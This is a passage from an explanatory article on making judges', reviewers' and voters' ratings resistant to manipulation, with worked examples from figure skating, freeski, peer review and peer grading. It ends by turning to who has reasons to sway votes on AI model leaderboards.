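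Critics objected that outsiders could no longer check individual judges for bias. The US skating federation agreed and kept publishing each judge's marks at its national competitions.

Zitzewitz couldn't compare individual judges after the change, but he could still compare a skater's average score with and without a compatriot on the panel. Before the change, a compatriot judge raised the average by 0.053 points on the old 12-point scale. In the next two seasons, with the same scoring system but anonymous judges, the advantage was 0.064 points, about 20% larger. The increase was not statistically significant, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true advantage could have fallen or risen.

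The ISU had also enlarged the panels from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have reduced the advantage. Skaters competing at home, who had seen no measurable gain before, now scored 0.124 points higher. They may have skated better in front of a home crowd, but Zitzewitz suspects that judges may also have become more generous to them.

The ISU then introduced a new scoring system that gave judges' opinions less weight. To compare the two systems, Zitzewitz measured the compatriot advantage as a percentage of the usual standard deviation of scores among skaters in the same round. It was 4.3% before the scandal, 5.2% with anonymous judges and 5.1% under the new system. Anonymity may have prevented some deals, but it did not appear to reduce the total advantage.

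Leaving out scores at random could also change who won which medal. At the 2006 World Championships, the silver and bronze medallists in the pairs event would have swapped places if every judge's marks had been eligible to count.

The ISU had promised to monitor the judges itself. Zitzewitz argues that a single internal monitor is easier to influence than a crowd of competing outsiders, and he recommended publishing the marks again as a ready-made dataset. Judges who want to enforce a deal will look up a few marks even when it is inconvenient, so a ready-made dataset mainly helps outsiders who need to analyse thousands. The ISU began identifying each judge's marks again in 2016/17, which made Liu and Shen's study possible.

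Delaying publication would not have solved the problem either. A short delay stops judges from compensating, but a federation can still check the next day whether its partner kept a promise.

### Choosing what to hide

| What to hide | From whom | Until when | What it hinders | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other raters' scores and the average | Raters | They have submitted their own score | Herding and exact compensation | Raters can't correct an unfair attack, and shoppers lose information if they are also the raters |
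| An item's earned rank | A random sample of voters | They have voted | Votes meant to move an item up or down | The sample sees a less useful order |
| Each side's review of the other | Both sides | Both have submitted, or a deadline passes | Retaliation and exchanges of praise | Warnings appear later, and fewer people may take part |
| Individual ratings, with the average public | The person rated | Permanently | Retaliation | The person rated can't answer a specific complaint, and new sellers have no score until enough ratings arrive |
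| The exact rule for discounting suspicious votes | Everyone outside the platform | Permanently | Campaigns designed to get past the rule | Users can't check whether the platform discounts honest votes |
| Which judge gave which score | The public | Permanently | Possibly pressure on judges and the enforcement of deals | Outsiders can't check individual judges for bias |

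## Choosing how to combine the scores

Some raters will misreport whatever the organiser hides from them. A suitable aggregation rule can limit how far one false score moves the result.

### One false score on a panel of seven

Seven judges score a gymnast's routine from 0 to 100. Six of them honestly give 84, 86, 87, 88, 89 and 90. The seventh thinks the routine deserves 87 but gives it 97 because the gymnast is a compatriot. Compared with an honest 87, the false score raises the mean by 1.43 points, from 87.29 to 88.71. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores, rises by 0.6, from 87.4 to 88. The median rises by 1, from 87 to 88.

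Trimming removes the 97, but the judge still gains something. If everyone had been honest, the 90 would have been dropped as the highest score, but now it counts. A false 90 would have raised the trimmed mean as much as the 97 did, and even an 88 would have moved the median just as far. Under the mean, by contrast, each extra point of exaggeration raises the result by a seventh of a point.

The differences are larger for a saboteur, because these scores are near the top of the scale. If the seventh judge gave 0, the mean would fall to 74.86 and the trimmed mean to 86.8, while the median would stay at 87.

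The median works best when the middle scores are close together. Suppose the panel is divided, and the three most generous judges give 92, 93 and 94 instead of 88, 89 and 90. The false 97 then raises the median by five points, from 87 to 92, but the trimmed mean by only 1.4.

The number of judges who misreport also matters. In the table, the judges on the original panel whose sincere scores are 87, 87, 86 and 88 switch to 97 one after another.

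| Judges who give a false 97 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.29 | 87.4 | 87 |
| One | 88.71 | 88 | 88 |
| Two | 90.14 | 90 | 89 |
| Three | 91.71 | 92.2 | 90 |
| Four | 93 | 94 | 97 |

With two false scores, trimming removes only one. With three, trimming makes the average worse, because it removes only one of them and also removes the honest 84, which would have pulled the average down. The median stays within the range of the honest scores until the dishonest judges are a majority, and then it jumps to 97.

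The median has drawbacks even when every judge is honest. If judges' errors follow a bell curve and the panel is large, the median needs about 57% more judges to match the precision of the mean. Medians of whole-number scores also produce many ties.

### Why exaggerating gains nothing under a median

A median can also remove a rater's reason to misreport. Suppose each rater has one preferred result and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction, which economists call *single-peaked* preferences. If the median decides the result, no rater with these preferences can do better than to report the result they prefer.

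To see why, suppose the seven judges want the routine to get 84, 86, 87, 87, 88, 89 and 90. The median is 87. The judge who wants 84 can't bring it down by giving a 0, because their score was already below the median, and raising their score above 87 would only push the median further up, to 88. The judges who want more than 87 can't raise the median either, because their scores are already above it. Those who want 87 already have it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, gives a similar explanation and adds that no group of raters can all gain by misreporting together.

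On a panel with an even number of judges, the organiser should publish one of the two middle scores, such as the lower one, rather than their average. Suppose six judges want 84, 86, 87, 88, 89 and 90. If they all report honestly, the average of the middle two is 87.5, but the judge who wants 88 could raise it to 88 by reporting 89.

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied rules that treat all raters alike and never choose a result if everyone would prefer another. He proved that if raters have single-peaked preferences and report only the result they like best, every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of the raters' ballots and fixed ballots that the organiser adds in advance. There is one fewer fixed ballot than there are raters. With seven judges, putting three fixed ballots at 0 and three at 100 gives the ordinary median, putting all six at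 0 gives the lowest score, and putting all six at 100 gives the highest.

Spreading the fixed ballots evenly over the scale approximates the mean, and is the rule that gave the settled average for the five film critics. It works badly when scores are bunched together, as the gymnast's are. The fixed ballots would be at about 14, 29, 43, 57, 71 and 86, and the routine would get 85.7 with or without the false 97. But a much better routine, with one score of 85 and six of 95, would also get 85.7.

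### When the result a judge wants is biased

Moulin's theorem applies to the result a rater wants. The seventh judge's sincere score is 87, but the result this judge wants is 97, so the judge's best report under the median is 97. The theorem guarantees only that the judge gains nothing by going up to 100.

The median therefore deals better with compensatory voting than with favouritism. Under the median, the fifth cake judge would have no reason to give a 3, since the cake would get 8 either way, but the baker's brother would still give it a 10.

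Contests that score several qualities separately, such as difficulty and style, can use a median for each. The theory of strategyproof rules extends to this case if raters' preferences are *separable* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021, *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*). Preferences are separable when the result a rater wants for one quality doesn't depend on the result for another. A judge who cares about the total doesn't have separable preferences, and can inflate the style score to make up for a panel difficulty score that seems too low.

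The median can also fail when a rater's preferences have more than one peak. Suppose a committee of seven uses the median to decide whether to pay for none, half or all of a bridge. One member wants the whole bridge but would rather have no bridge than half of one. This member knows that three colleagues have voted for nothing and one for half, so the whole bridge can't win. An honest vote might lead to half a bridge, so the member can do better by voting for nothing, which guarantees that no bridge is built.

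This member needed to know four of the other six votes to be sure that lying would not backfire. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) shows that four is the minimum for a median of seven votes, and that the minimum is (n + 1)/2 for any odd number of voters n. With an odd number of voters, no rule has a higher minimum than the median among rules under which everyone names one option, all votes count alike, a unanimous choice wins, and a winning option can't lose by gaining a vote.

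Some rules offer few opportunities to gain by lying but make those opportunities easy to exploit. For example, a committee might keep the status quo unless every member names the same alternative. A member who learns that even one colleague has named a different alternative knows their own favourite has no chance. If they prefer the colleague's choice to the status quo, they can safely name it instead.

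### Choosing among three or more candidates

Judges often care more about who wins than about the exact scores. Candidates don't usually have a natural order from low to high, so Moulin's solution may not be available. The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s, applies when at least three candidates could win, voters may have any order of preference, and the rule leaves nothing to chance. The only strategyproof rule is then a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

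A third candidate can give a judge a reason to vote strategically. Suppose three of seven judges name A as their favourite, three name B, and one names C. If the judge who likes C best prefers B to A, that judge can break the tie in B's favour by naming B instead. With only two candidates, no judge has a reason to abandon their favourite, so a majority vote is strategyproof.

The theorem rules out any formula that makes honesty every judge's best choice in every such contest, whether the judges give scores, rankings or single names. Taking medians doesn't avoid the problem. If the gymnast and a rival would both have had a median of 87, the seventh judge's 97 makes the gymnast the winner.

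Under the theorem, some rules can still be easier to exploit than others. Suppose four judges rank five gymnasts A, B, C, D, E, and three rank them B, A, C, D, E. Under the Borda count, which gives a gymnast one point for every gymnast a judge ranks below them, A has 25 points and B has 24. If one of B's supporters moves A to the bottom, A falls to 22 and B wins, even though four of the seven judges prefer A.

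That judge could do so much damage only because there were three weaker gymnasts to place above A. Using the median would have prevented the damage in this case, because A's median rank is first and B's is second both before and after the false ranking. Bradley-Terry rankings of AI models are closely related to the Borda count, so false votes for weak models against a strong one can affect them in a similar way.

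### Stretching a budget of votes

Some organisers give voters a limited budget of points, so exaggerating about one item leaves fewer points for the others. In one such system, a vote of v uses v² points, and votes can be negative. A voter with 500 points and 50 essays to judge can give five favourites a 10 each and the rest a 0, which uses all 500 points (5 × 10²).

The voter can get the same effect for less. Giving the favourites a 9 and the other 45 essays a −1 keeps the gap at 10, and only the gaps affect the ranking. The cost is

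5 × 81 + 45 × 1 = 450

The voter can use the 50 points saved to widen the gap. In general, a voter can subtract their average vote, which is 1 here, from every vote and then scale the votes up to use the whole budget. If fractional votes are allowed, the gap in this example grows from 10 to about 10.5. For a voter who likes half of the essays, it grows by 41%, from about 4.5 to 6.3.

Voters who know the trick therefore have more influence than those who don't. When one online forum used a budget like this to choose its best posts, the average vote was well above zero, so most voters probably left some of their influence unused. Authors couldn't vote on their own posts, but they could help their posts by voting everything else down.

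An organiser can remove both advantages by subtracting each voter's average vote over the posts they may vote on, then scaling the votes to fit the budget. But an author can still single out a close rival for a low vote. The adjustment also makes individual votes harder to interpret, since a slightly negative vote no longer means the voter disliked the post.

### Testing the rules in the laboratory

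In laboratory experiments, people exaggerated less under a median than under a mean, but many still misreported. Puppe and Rollmann put 120 participants in groups of five, and each group divided a budget of 100 among three public projects. Each participant had a preferred division and earned more the closer the group's decision came to it. Half the groups used the mean of the proposals for each project.

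The other groups used the median for each project, scaled so that the total was 100. For example, if three people propose 50/50/0, 50/0/50 and 0/50/50, each project has a median of 50, and the medians add up to 150. Scaling them down to 100 gives each project a third of the money.

About 19% of proposals were exactly sincere under the median rule, compared with 6% under the mean. Participants' average payoff was also about 18% higher under the median. Puppe and Rollmann chose preferences for which both rules would give the same result if everyone followed the simplest equilibrium, so this difference came from how people behaved under each rule.

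Scaling the medians creates some opportunities to manipulate them. One participant who wanted a 20/20/60 division would have got 12.5/12.5/75 if everyone had been honest. Proposing 35/35/30 would have produced exactly 20/20/60, but nobody in this position found that strategy.

Much of the lying under the median did not make the result worse for the person who lied. About 60% of proposals were best replies to honest proposals from the rest of the group, but most of these best replies were not sincere. Participants who could decide the result were sincere more often than the others, in 30% of cases against 16%. Some participants said afterwards that they had misreported to irritate the others.

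Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) also tested the trimmed mean in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*. They argue that trimming leaves people with a reason to exaggerate unless it removes everything except the median. Suppose five people want results of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. Under the mean, the first three vote 0 and the other two vote 100, so the result is 40. Trimming removes one 0 and one 100, but the remaining votes are still extreme and average 33. If only one person moderates their vote, they like the new result no better and often like it less. Under the median, the result is 25.

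In the experiment, 135 students in Cyprus voted in groups of five on a number from 1 to 100. Each student had an ideal number and earned more the closer the result came to it. Everyone could see the others' ideals and watch their votes change until time ran out. The table gives average distances in points. The middle voter is the one whose ideal was the median of the group's ideals.

| Rule | From a vote to the voter's ideal | From the middle voter's vote to their ideal | From the result to the mean of the ideals |
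|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.3 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 19.5 | 14.3 | 8.2 |
| Median | 12.5 | 2.8 | 11.2 |

Dropping the highest and lowest votes made almost no difference to how much people exaggerated overall. The median made votes much more honest, but its results were further from the honest average than the plain mean of the exaggerated votes. Louis and colleagues had deliberately chosen sets of ideals for which the rules would give different results, so the gap would probably be smaller on a panel with more balanced opinions. Still, choosing the rule that produces the most honest votes won't necessarily get an organiser closer to the honest average.

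In the journal version of the work, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) report that more trimming raised participants' average payoff but lowered the payoff of the person who did worst.

### What happened when freeski judges' scores were trimmed

Professional judges, unlike the students, have a reputation to protect, and trimming can draw attention to their bias. In freeski halfpipe, skiers perform tricks on their way down a snow channel, and each judge gives the whole run a single score from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, a run's result was the mean of five judges' scores. The international ski federation then began using six judges, or occasionally seven, and dropping the highest and lowest scores. The official results show the dropped scores crossed out, next to the ones that counted.

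A very high score from a judge who wants to help a compatriot still raises the result a little, as the 97 did for the gymnast. But it is also more likely to be crossed out in public, and a judge whose scores for compatriots are often crossed out may look biased.

Krumer and colleagues studied 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs at World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons. They compared each judge's score for a compatriot with the other judges' scores for the same run, adjusting for how lenient the judge was that season. Before trimming, judges gave compatriots an extra 0.365 points on average. After trimming, the bonus was 0.125 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

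| Measure | Without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Compatriot bonus, all runs | 0.365 points | 0.125 points |
| Compatriot bonus, men's finals | 0.635 points | 0.105 points |
| Compatriot bonus, women's finals | 0.477 points | 0.468 points |
| Compatriot judge gave the highest score, men | 28.1% (20% expected by chance) | 19.4% (16.7% expected) |
| Compatriot judge gave the highest score, women | 27.9% (20% expected) | 21.2% (16.7% expected) |

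After the change, Krumer and colleagues found no significant bonus in any of the groups they examined, but this doesn't prove that favouritism had gone. In women's competitions, judges still gave compatriots the panel's highest score significantly more often than chance would predict. The overall fall of 0.24 points is not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.57 points to a rise of about 0.09. The bonus fell most clearly in men's finals, where the stakes were high, but hardly changed in women's finals.

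The larger panel can explain part of the fall. Krumer and colleagues measured the bonus against the average of the other judges' scores. If the added judge always gave the same score as the compatriot judge, that average would move a fifth of the way towards that score, and the measured bonus would shrink by 20% even if nobody changed their behaviour. This would account for at most 0.073 points of the 0.24-point fall.

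Other changes are harder to rule out as causes. From about the 2019/20 season, the head judge received an automatic alert when scores were unusually far apart, which might also have discouraged favouritism. The judges also changed, and only 12 of the 55 in the data worked both before and after trimming began. A comparison with snowboard halfpipe, which has always trimmed scores, could show whether favouritism was declining anyway.

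The freeski results are compatible with those from figure skating, where about 97% of a typical judge's compatriot premium survives trimming. Trimming can change how judges score even if it has little effect on scores they have already given. Liu and Shen calculated the effect on existing scores, while Krumer and colleagues asked whether judges give different scores when they know about the trimming. Before the rule change, the freeski bonus was only about a sixth of the usual spread between judges' scores for a run, so trimming those scores would have removed very little of it.

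Trimming doesn't always deter favouritism, since figure skating judges still favour compatriots when their marks are trimmed. One possible reason is that skating trims the marks for each element separately, so a biased judge may have a few scattered marks dropped instead of one conspicuous score. Liu and Shen find that, even among judges the skating union investigated, trimming removes a substantial share of the bias only in the most extreme cases.

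An organiser who hopes to deter favouritism by trimming should therefore make the dropped scores easy to see and publish how often each judge gives compatriots or colleagues the panel's highest score. On a panel of six, an honest judge should give the highest score about one time in six. A judge who does so much more often for compatriots, over many performances, is worth investigating.

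## Deciding who rates whom and how to reward honesty

A median or a trimmed mean limits how far one false score moves a result, but a contestant who rates rivals can still gain by marking them down. An organiser can arrange the rating so that nobody's report affects their own chances, or pay raters so that they lose more by lying than they gain.

### Letting another group pick the winners

Under an *impartial mechanism*, a rater's report cannot affect the rater's own chance of winning. A common way to achieve this is *partition*. The organiser randomly splits the entrants into groups, asks everyone to rank only entrants from other groups, and picks a fixed number of winners from each group.

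Suppose eight designers compete for two equal prizes. A's design is the best, B's is second, and so on down to H's. They are split by a draw into two groups, with A, C, E and G in one and B, D, F and H in the other. Each group ranks the other's designs, and the top design in each group wins. If everyone is honest, the prizes go to A and B. C would like A to fail but has no say over A's ranking. C would gain nothing by marking B down, because C and B are competing for different prizes.

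Partition works less well when the draw puts A and B in the same group. Three of the seven remaining places are in A's group, so this has a 3 in 7 chance of happening. A and B can't both win then, and one prize goes to a weaker design. In the worst draw, which has a 1 in 35 chance, A, B, C and D share a group, and E wins a prize ahead of B, C and D.

Olckers and Walsh describe a fix by Aziz and colleagues that uses more than two groups and lets the grades decide how many winners each group gets. If outsiders grade both A and B highly, their group can receive both prizes. To keep this impartial, the organiser can require every rater to give the same total number of points, all to other groups, so that no rater can change their own group's share. The organiser then uses a lottery to round the shares to whole prizes.

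Partitioning also restricts who can review what. If only two authors at a conference work on an obscure topic and the draw puts them in the same group, neither can review the other's paper, and someone less expert has to. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, call this loss of expertise the price of strategyproofness. They developed methods for assigning reviewers with guarantees about match quality.

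### How good an impartial rule can be

Theorists often study a simpler contest, in which people nominate one another for a single prize and the ideal winner has the most nominations. They ask what fraction of that top number a rule's winner will have on average, even in the worst case. Alon and colleagues proved in 2011 that partition guarantees a quarter if the organiser uses two groups and tosses a coin to decide which one supplies the winner. The most popular person's group wins the toss half the time, and on average about half of that person's nominations come from the other group and therefore count. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) extends this guarantee to contests that restrict who can win together, for example by allowing at most two winners from one department.

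No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner will have, on average, more than half as many nominations as the most-nominated person. Suppose only two people enter, and they nominate each other. At least one of them, A, has at most a 50% chance of winning. If A withdraws the nomination of B, A becomes the only person with a nomination and should always win. But under an impartial rule, A's own report can't change A's chance of winning, so it is still at most 50%.

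Fischer and Klimm's *permutation mechanism* reaches this limit. The organiser puts the entrants in a random order and goes down the line, keeping track of a provisional winner. Each later entrant replaces the provisional winner if they have at least as many nominations from people earlier in the line. The organiser counts a person's nominations only when that person can no longer win. The guarantee rises from a half to two thirds if everyone nominates exactly one person. Bousquet and colleagues designed another rule that comes close to the ideal when the most popular entrant has enough nominations.

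An organiser may also have a forecast of who deserves to win, perhaps from last year's results. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (2025) shows that using one involves a trade-off. With a single prize, the fraction a rule guarantees when the forecast is right plus the fraction it guarantees when the forecast may be wrong can't exceed one. For example, a rule that guarantees 70% with a correct forecast can guarantee at most 30% when the forecast may be wrong.

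All these rules use a lottery at some stage. Holzman and Moulin proved in 2013 that if everyone nominates one person and somebody must win, any impartial rule without a lottery will sometimes give the prize to a person nobody nominated, or deny it to a person everyone else nominated. An organiser who can withhold the prize can use a simpler rule and award it only to someone with more than half of the nominations. Since people can't nominate themselves, they can't affect whether they pass that threshold.

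### Are people honest when lying gains them nothing?

An impartial mechanism removes one reason to lie, but it doesn't give people a reason to be honest. People whose reports can't affect their own chances may still rank carelessly or act on a grudge. Grieder and Schuhmacher tested how people behave in this position in *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* (2025).

In one experiment, 200 business students worked in 50 teams, each with a manager and three employees. In each of eight rounds, every employee received 40 points and chose how many to contribute to the team's work. Each point contributed added 1.5 points to a bonus pool. The employees saw each other's contributions, but the manager did not. Each employee then proposed how to divide the pool. In half of the teams, employees could include themselves in their proposals. In the others, they could divide the pool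 only between their two colleagues. Either the average of the three proposals set the bonuses, or the manager read the proposals and decided.

The table shows how far the average proposed bonus was from one that matched the person's contribution, and how much effort the employees made.

| What set the bonuses | Could employees propose a bonus for themselves? | Average distortion, in points | Average effort, out of 40 |
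|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the proposals | Yes | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Average of the proposals | No | 4.8 | 27.4 |
| Manager's decision | Yes | 11.2 | 19.7 |
| Manager's decision | No | 5.8 | 19.7 |

When employees left themselves out of their proposals and the average set the bonuses, they couldn't affect their own pay, and most of the distortion disappeared. These teams began with the same effort as the others but increased it over the eight rounds, apparently because the employees found the bonuses fair. Proposals also became more honest when a manager set the bonuses, but effort did not rise. The managers tended to give low contributors more than employees proposed, and high contributors less.

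When employees can't allocate points to themselves, the hardest worker gets a smaller share. Suppose one of three employees contributes 40 points and the other two nothing, so the pool is 60. Each employee's proposal controls a third of the pool, and the hard worker has to give those 20 points to the two idle colleagues. Even if everyone is honest, the hard worker gets 40 points instead of 60. The loss is smaller in larger teams. Each version of the experiment had only 12 or 13 teams, so the size of the gain in effort is uncertain.

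### Deals that impartiality does not stop

Impartiality protects against people who act alone. Suppose the eight designers are again in the groups A, C, E, G and B, D, F, H, and each group ranks the other's members by the Borda count. With honest rankings, B beats D by 12 points to 8, and A beats C by the same margin.

C and D now agree to help each other. C ranks D first and B last, which leaves B and D tied on 9 points. D does the same for C, who ties with A. If a coin toss settles each tie, C and D each have an even chance of a prize they could not have won honestly. C's ranking still has no effect on C's own result, as impartiality requires, but C gains from D's ranking, which C obtained by promising a favour.

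An organiser who knows which entrants are friends can put them in the same group, where they can't rank each other. Unknown friendships and deals between strangers are harder to guard against. Alon and colleagues proved that when people can nominate any number of others for a fixed number of prizes, no rule can both resist manipulation by groups and choose good winners.

### Assigning reviewers by lottery

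A member of a collusion ring can give an ally's paper a high score only if assigned to review it. Large conferences usually assign papers with software that calculates how well each reviewer matches each paper, using the reviewer's publications and requests, or *bids*. The software then chooses the assignment with the best total match. A colluding reviewer can therefore bid for an ally's paper and against all the others.

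Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, replace this fixed assignment with a lottery.

1. The organiser sets a cap, such as 50%, on the chance that any reviewer receives any particular paper.
2. The software finds the chances that give the highest expected similarity while respecting the cap, the number of reviews each paper needs and the number of papers each reviewer can take.
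3. The software draws an assignment at random, using those chances.

A reviewer then has at most a 50% chance of getting the chosen paper, however they bid. If two authors need to review each other's papers and the draws are independent, both succeed at most a quarter of the time. The cap also limits a kind of sabotage that impartiality doesn't address, by reviewers who have no paper at stake but want to block research they dislike.

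The lottery matches reviewers to papers less closely. Jecmen and colleagues tested it on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. A 50% cap kept 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity. They could also keep close associates, such as colleagues from one institution, from reviewing the same paper. In simulations with groups of 15 reviewers, this restriction did not reduce similarity any further.

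Similarity only predicts how well someone will review a paper, so a 9% loss of similarity doesn't mean that reviews are 9% worse. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) used the lottery to estimate the effect on the reviews. They studied a small workshop and the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. The lottery had sent some papers to reviewers who were not the software's first choice, so the researchers could compare different kinds of match. They found that randomisation reduced review quality only slightly, but they measured quality by how expert and confident reviewers said they were, which may differ from how good their reviews were.

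The cap applies to each reviewer-paper pair separately, so a large ring can still succeed. Suppose a paper needs three reviews and six members of a ring are its best matches. With a 50% cap, each member can have a 50% chance of reviewing it, which adds up to three expected reviews, so the ring could supply all of them. A lower cap would help, but it would further reduce the reviewers' expertise.

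Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, keep the cap and add two penalties, one for assigning papers to people who have bid for each other's work and one for giving one paper to several past co-authors. The first penalty misses a ring in which no two members bid for each other's papers. Their software can assign more than 20,000 papers in under 20 minutes.

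Colluders can also influence the matching without bidding. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) describes how a reviewer can edit a public list of publications to resemble an ally's paper, or the ally can add background sentences that resemble the reviewer's work. The cap still holds in these cases. The same paper suggests publishing a random sample of bids after the conference to give colluders more reason to fear discovery.

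### Paying raters to predict one another

Many raters with no entry of their own still lack a reason to be honest or make an effort. If the truth comes out later, as it does for a weather forecast, an organiser can pay raters for accuracy. For opinions that nobody can check, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, propose *peer prediction*, which pays a rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's report.

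Suppose two people try a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each forms an impression that is right 80% of the time, then reports "good" or "bad". If the first rater's impression is good, the product is good with a probability of 80%. The chance that the second rater's impression is also good is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The organiser therefore treats the report "good" as a forecast that the other rater has a 68% chance of saying "good", and the report "bad" as a forecast that this chance is 32%. The reward is 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. If both raters say "good", the error is 0.32 and the reward is 0.898. If the first says "good" and the other says "bad", the error is 0.68 and the reward is 0.538.

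When the second rater is honest, the first rater's average rewards after a good impression are

honest report: 0.68 × 0.898 + 0.32 × 0.538 = 0.78

false report: 0.32 × 0.898 + 0.68 × 0.538 = 0.65

The figures are the same after a bad impression. Honest reporting by both raters is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and they don't have to do the calculations themselves.

In this example, a flat payment whenever the two reports agree would also encourage honesty, but it can fail when one answer is more common than the other. In Miller and colleagues' own example, good products give a good impression 85% of the time and bad products 45%. When one rater has a bad impression, there is still a 54% chance that the other has a good one, so a rater paid only for agreement should say "good".

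Peer prediction corrects for this by treating a report of "bad" as a 54% forecast that the other rater will say "good", and a report of "good" as a 71% forecast. Saying "good" therefore earns a little more than saying "bad" if the other rater also says "good", and much less if they don't. With the squared-error reward, a disappointed rater earns 0.75 on average by reporting honestly and 0.72 by lying.

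These payments assume that the rater doesn't care about the result. If a rater gains £10 from a false report, honesty has to pay at least £10 more than lying. In the 80% example, the organiser could pay about £28 when the reports agree and nothing when they don't, and an honest rater would earn about £19 on average. That is a lot to pay for one rating, and the organiser seldom knows how much the rater stands to gain. The organiser also has to know how common good products are and how reliable the raters' impressions are, although past ratings can help estimate both.

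Hussam and colleagues used a version of peer prediction with the Indian entrepreneurs who ranked one another for business grants. They asked the entrepreneurs to rank their peers and to say how they thought others would rank the same people. Olckers and Walsh report that paying for accuracy in this way can discourage people from favouring friends and relatives.

### Rewarding agreement in science funding

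Plans in which applicants review each other have used a simpler reward, given for agreeing with the consensus. Merrifield and Saari proposed moving an astronomer's own telescope proposal up if their ranking of the others was close to the consensus. The US National Science Foundation's trial with research grants also rewarded agreement. Such a bonus discourages both sabotage and compensatory voting. A reviewer who marks down a proposal to offset ratings they think are too high moves away from the consensus and loses some of the bonus.

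Reviewers can also earn the bonus by guessing what others will say. Suppose a reviewer thinks an unusual proposal is the best of seven but expects the others to put it sixth. The reviewer can expect a larger bonus for putting it sixth too. If several reviewers admire the proposal but all reason this way, they will all rank it low. Close agreement between reviewers is therefore poor evidence that the bonus has improved their judgement. A funder would need another test, such as comparing the reviewers' rankings with those of experts who receive no bonus.

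### When every rater says "good"

Peer prediction has a similar weakness. If the second rater in the 80% example always says "good", the first rater earns 0.90 by doing the same and 0.54 by saying "bad". Always saying "good" is therefore another Nash equilibrium. It earns each rater more than the 0.78 that honest raters earn, and neither has to try the product. They don't need to make a deal, because a widespread habit of giving five stars would have the same effect.

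Later mechanisms try to reward every rater at least as much when everyone is honest as in any other equilibrium, according to *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018). Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a mechanism in 2013 in which people rate several items. It rewards them for agreeing about the same item and subtracts the agreement expected between reports on different items. In the 80% example, honest raters agree 68% of the time about the same product and 50% of the time about different ones, so they score 18 percentage points. Raters who always say "good" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero.

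Gao and colleagues argued in 2016 that this works only if raters have nothing easier to agree on. Suppose two students grade essays, half of which are long. If both call every long essay "good" and every short one "bad", they always agree about the same essay and agree half the time about different ones, so they score 50 points without reading the essays. Honest raters who are right 80% of the time score 18. Gao and colleagues recommend that the organiser check some of the items and reward raters for agreeing with the check.

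### Checking the graders

Chakraborty and colleagues designed TRUPEQA, a peer-grading system that uses such checks. An instructor grades a few papers and mixes them with the papers that students grade, without telling the students which they are. If a student gives 5 and 6 to papers the instructor gave 7 and 8, the system adds 2 to all the student's other scores, so students gain nothing by marking everyone down by the same amount.

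The final grade is a weighted average of the corrected scores and the usual class average. A grader whose errors are twice as widely spread as another's gets half the weight. If an appeal reveals a paper's true grade, graders whose scores moved the result closer to it earn a bonus.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared TRUPEQA with the median, which the online course company Coursera uses for peer grading. First-year computing students graded one another's quizzes over three rounds, 27 of them in a session that used the median and 42 in one that used TRUPEQA. Cash prizes depended on class rank, so students could gain by marking others down. On average, grades were nearly unbiased in the first two rounds, but in the third, grades in both sessions were too low by 13% to 17% of the available marks.

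A median can't correct for graders who nearly all err in the same direction. In the third round, the median gave 4 of the 27 students a mark of 1 instead of 2. TRUPEQA misgraded 1 of its 42 students, by half a mark. With numbers this small, chance could explain the difference, and the two systems were used in separate sessions.

It is also unclear whether the students marked one another down on purpose. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the grading became more competitive as students saw how others had marked them. But scores were about as low on questions that allowed appeals as on those that didn't, even though students had less to fear from marking others down unfairly when there were no appeals. The third question may instead have been harder to grade. TRUPEQA can correct a steady bias whatever its cause, but it can't correct the score when a grader recognises one friend's paper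 and inflates only that mark.

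## Measuring how far votes can move an AI leaderboard

An arena leaderboard ranks models by what visitors prefer. No preference is correct, so nobody can check the votes the way an instructor can check peer grades by grading a few of the papers. How much to trust the ranking depends on who has a reason to distort it and how many votes that would take.

### Who gains from a higher rank

Developers have the most obvious reason to try to sway the votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leaderboard Hacking* that a model's rank affects how many people use it, how much publicity and funding its developer gets, and eventually how much the developer earns.

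Arena has a large business to protect. In October 2026, it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Since September 2025, Arena has sold developers detailed analyses of how their models perform with its users, so the companies it ranks are also potential customers.

Other people bet on the ranking through the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, where contracts pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Both offer monthly contracts on who will be first on Arena's text leaderboard at a set time. Polymarket's trading volume on this question peaked at $36.3 million for December 2025 and was $4.2 million for October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). These figures count every trade, so they overstate what anyone could win. A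 single contract for November 2025 had 1,302 traders, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades.

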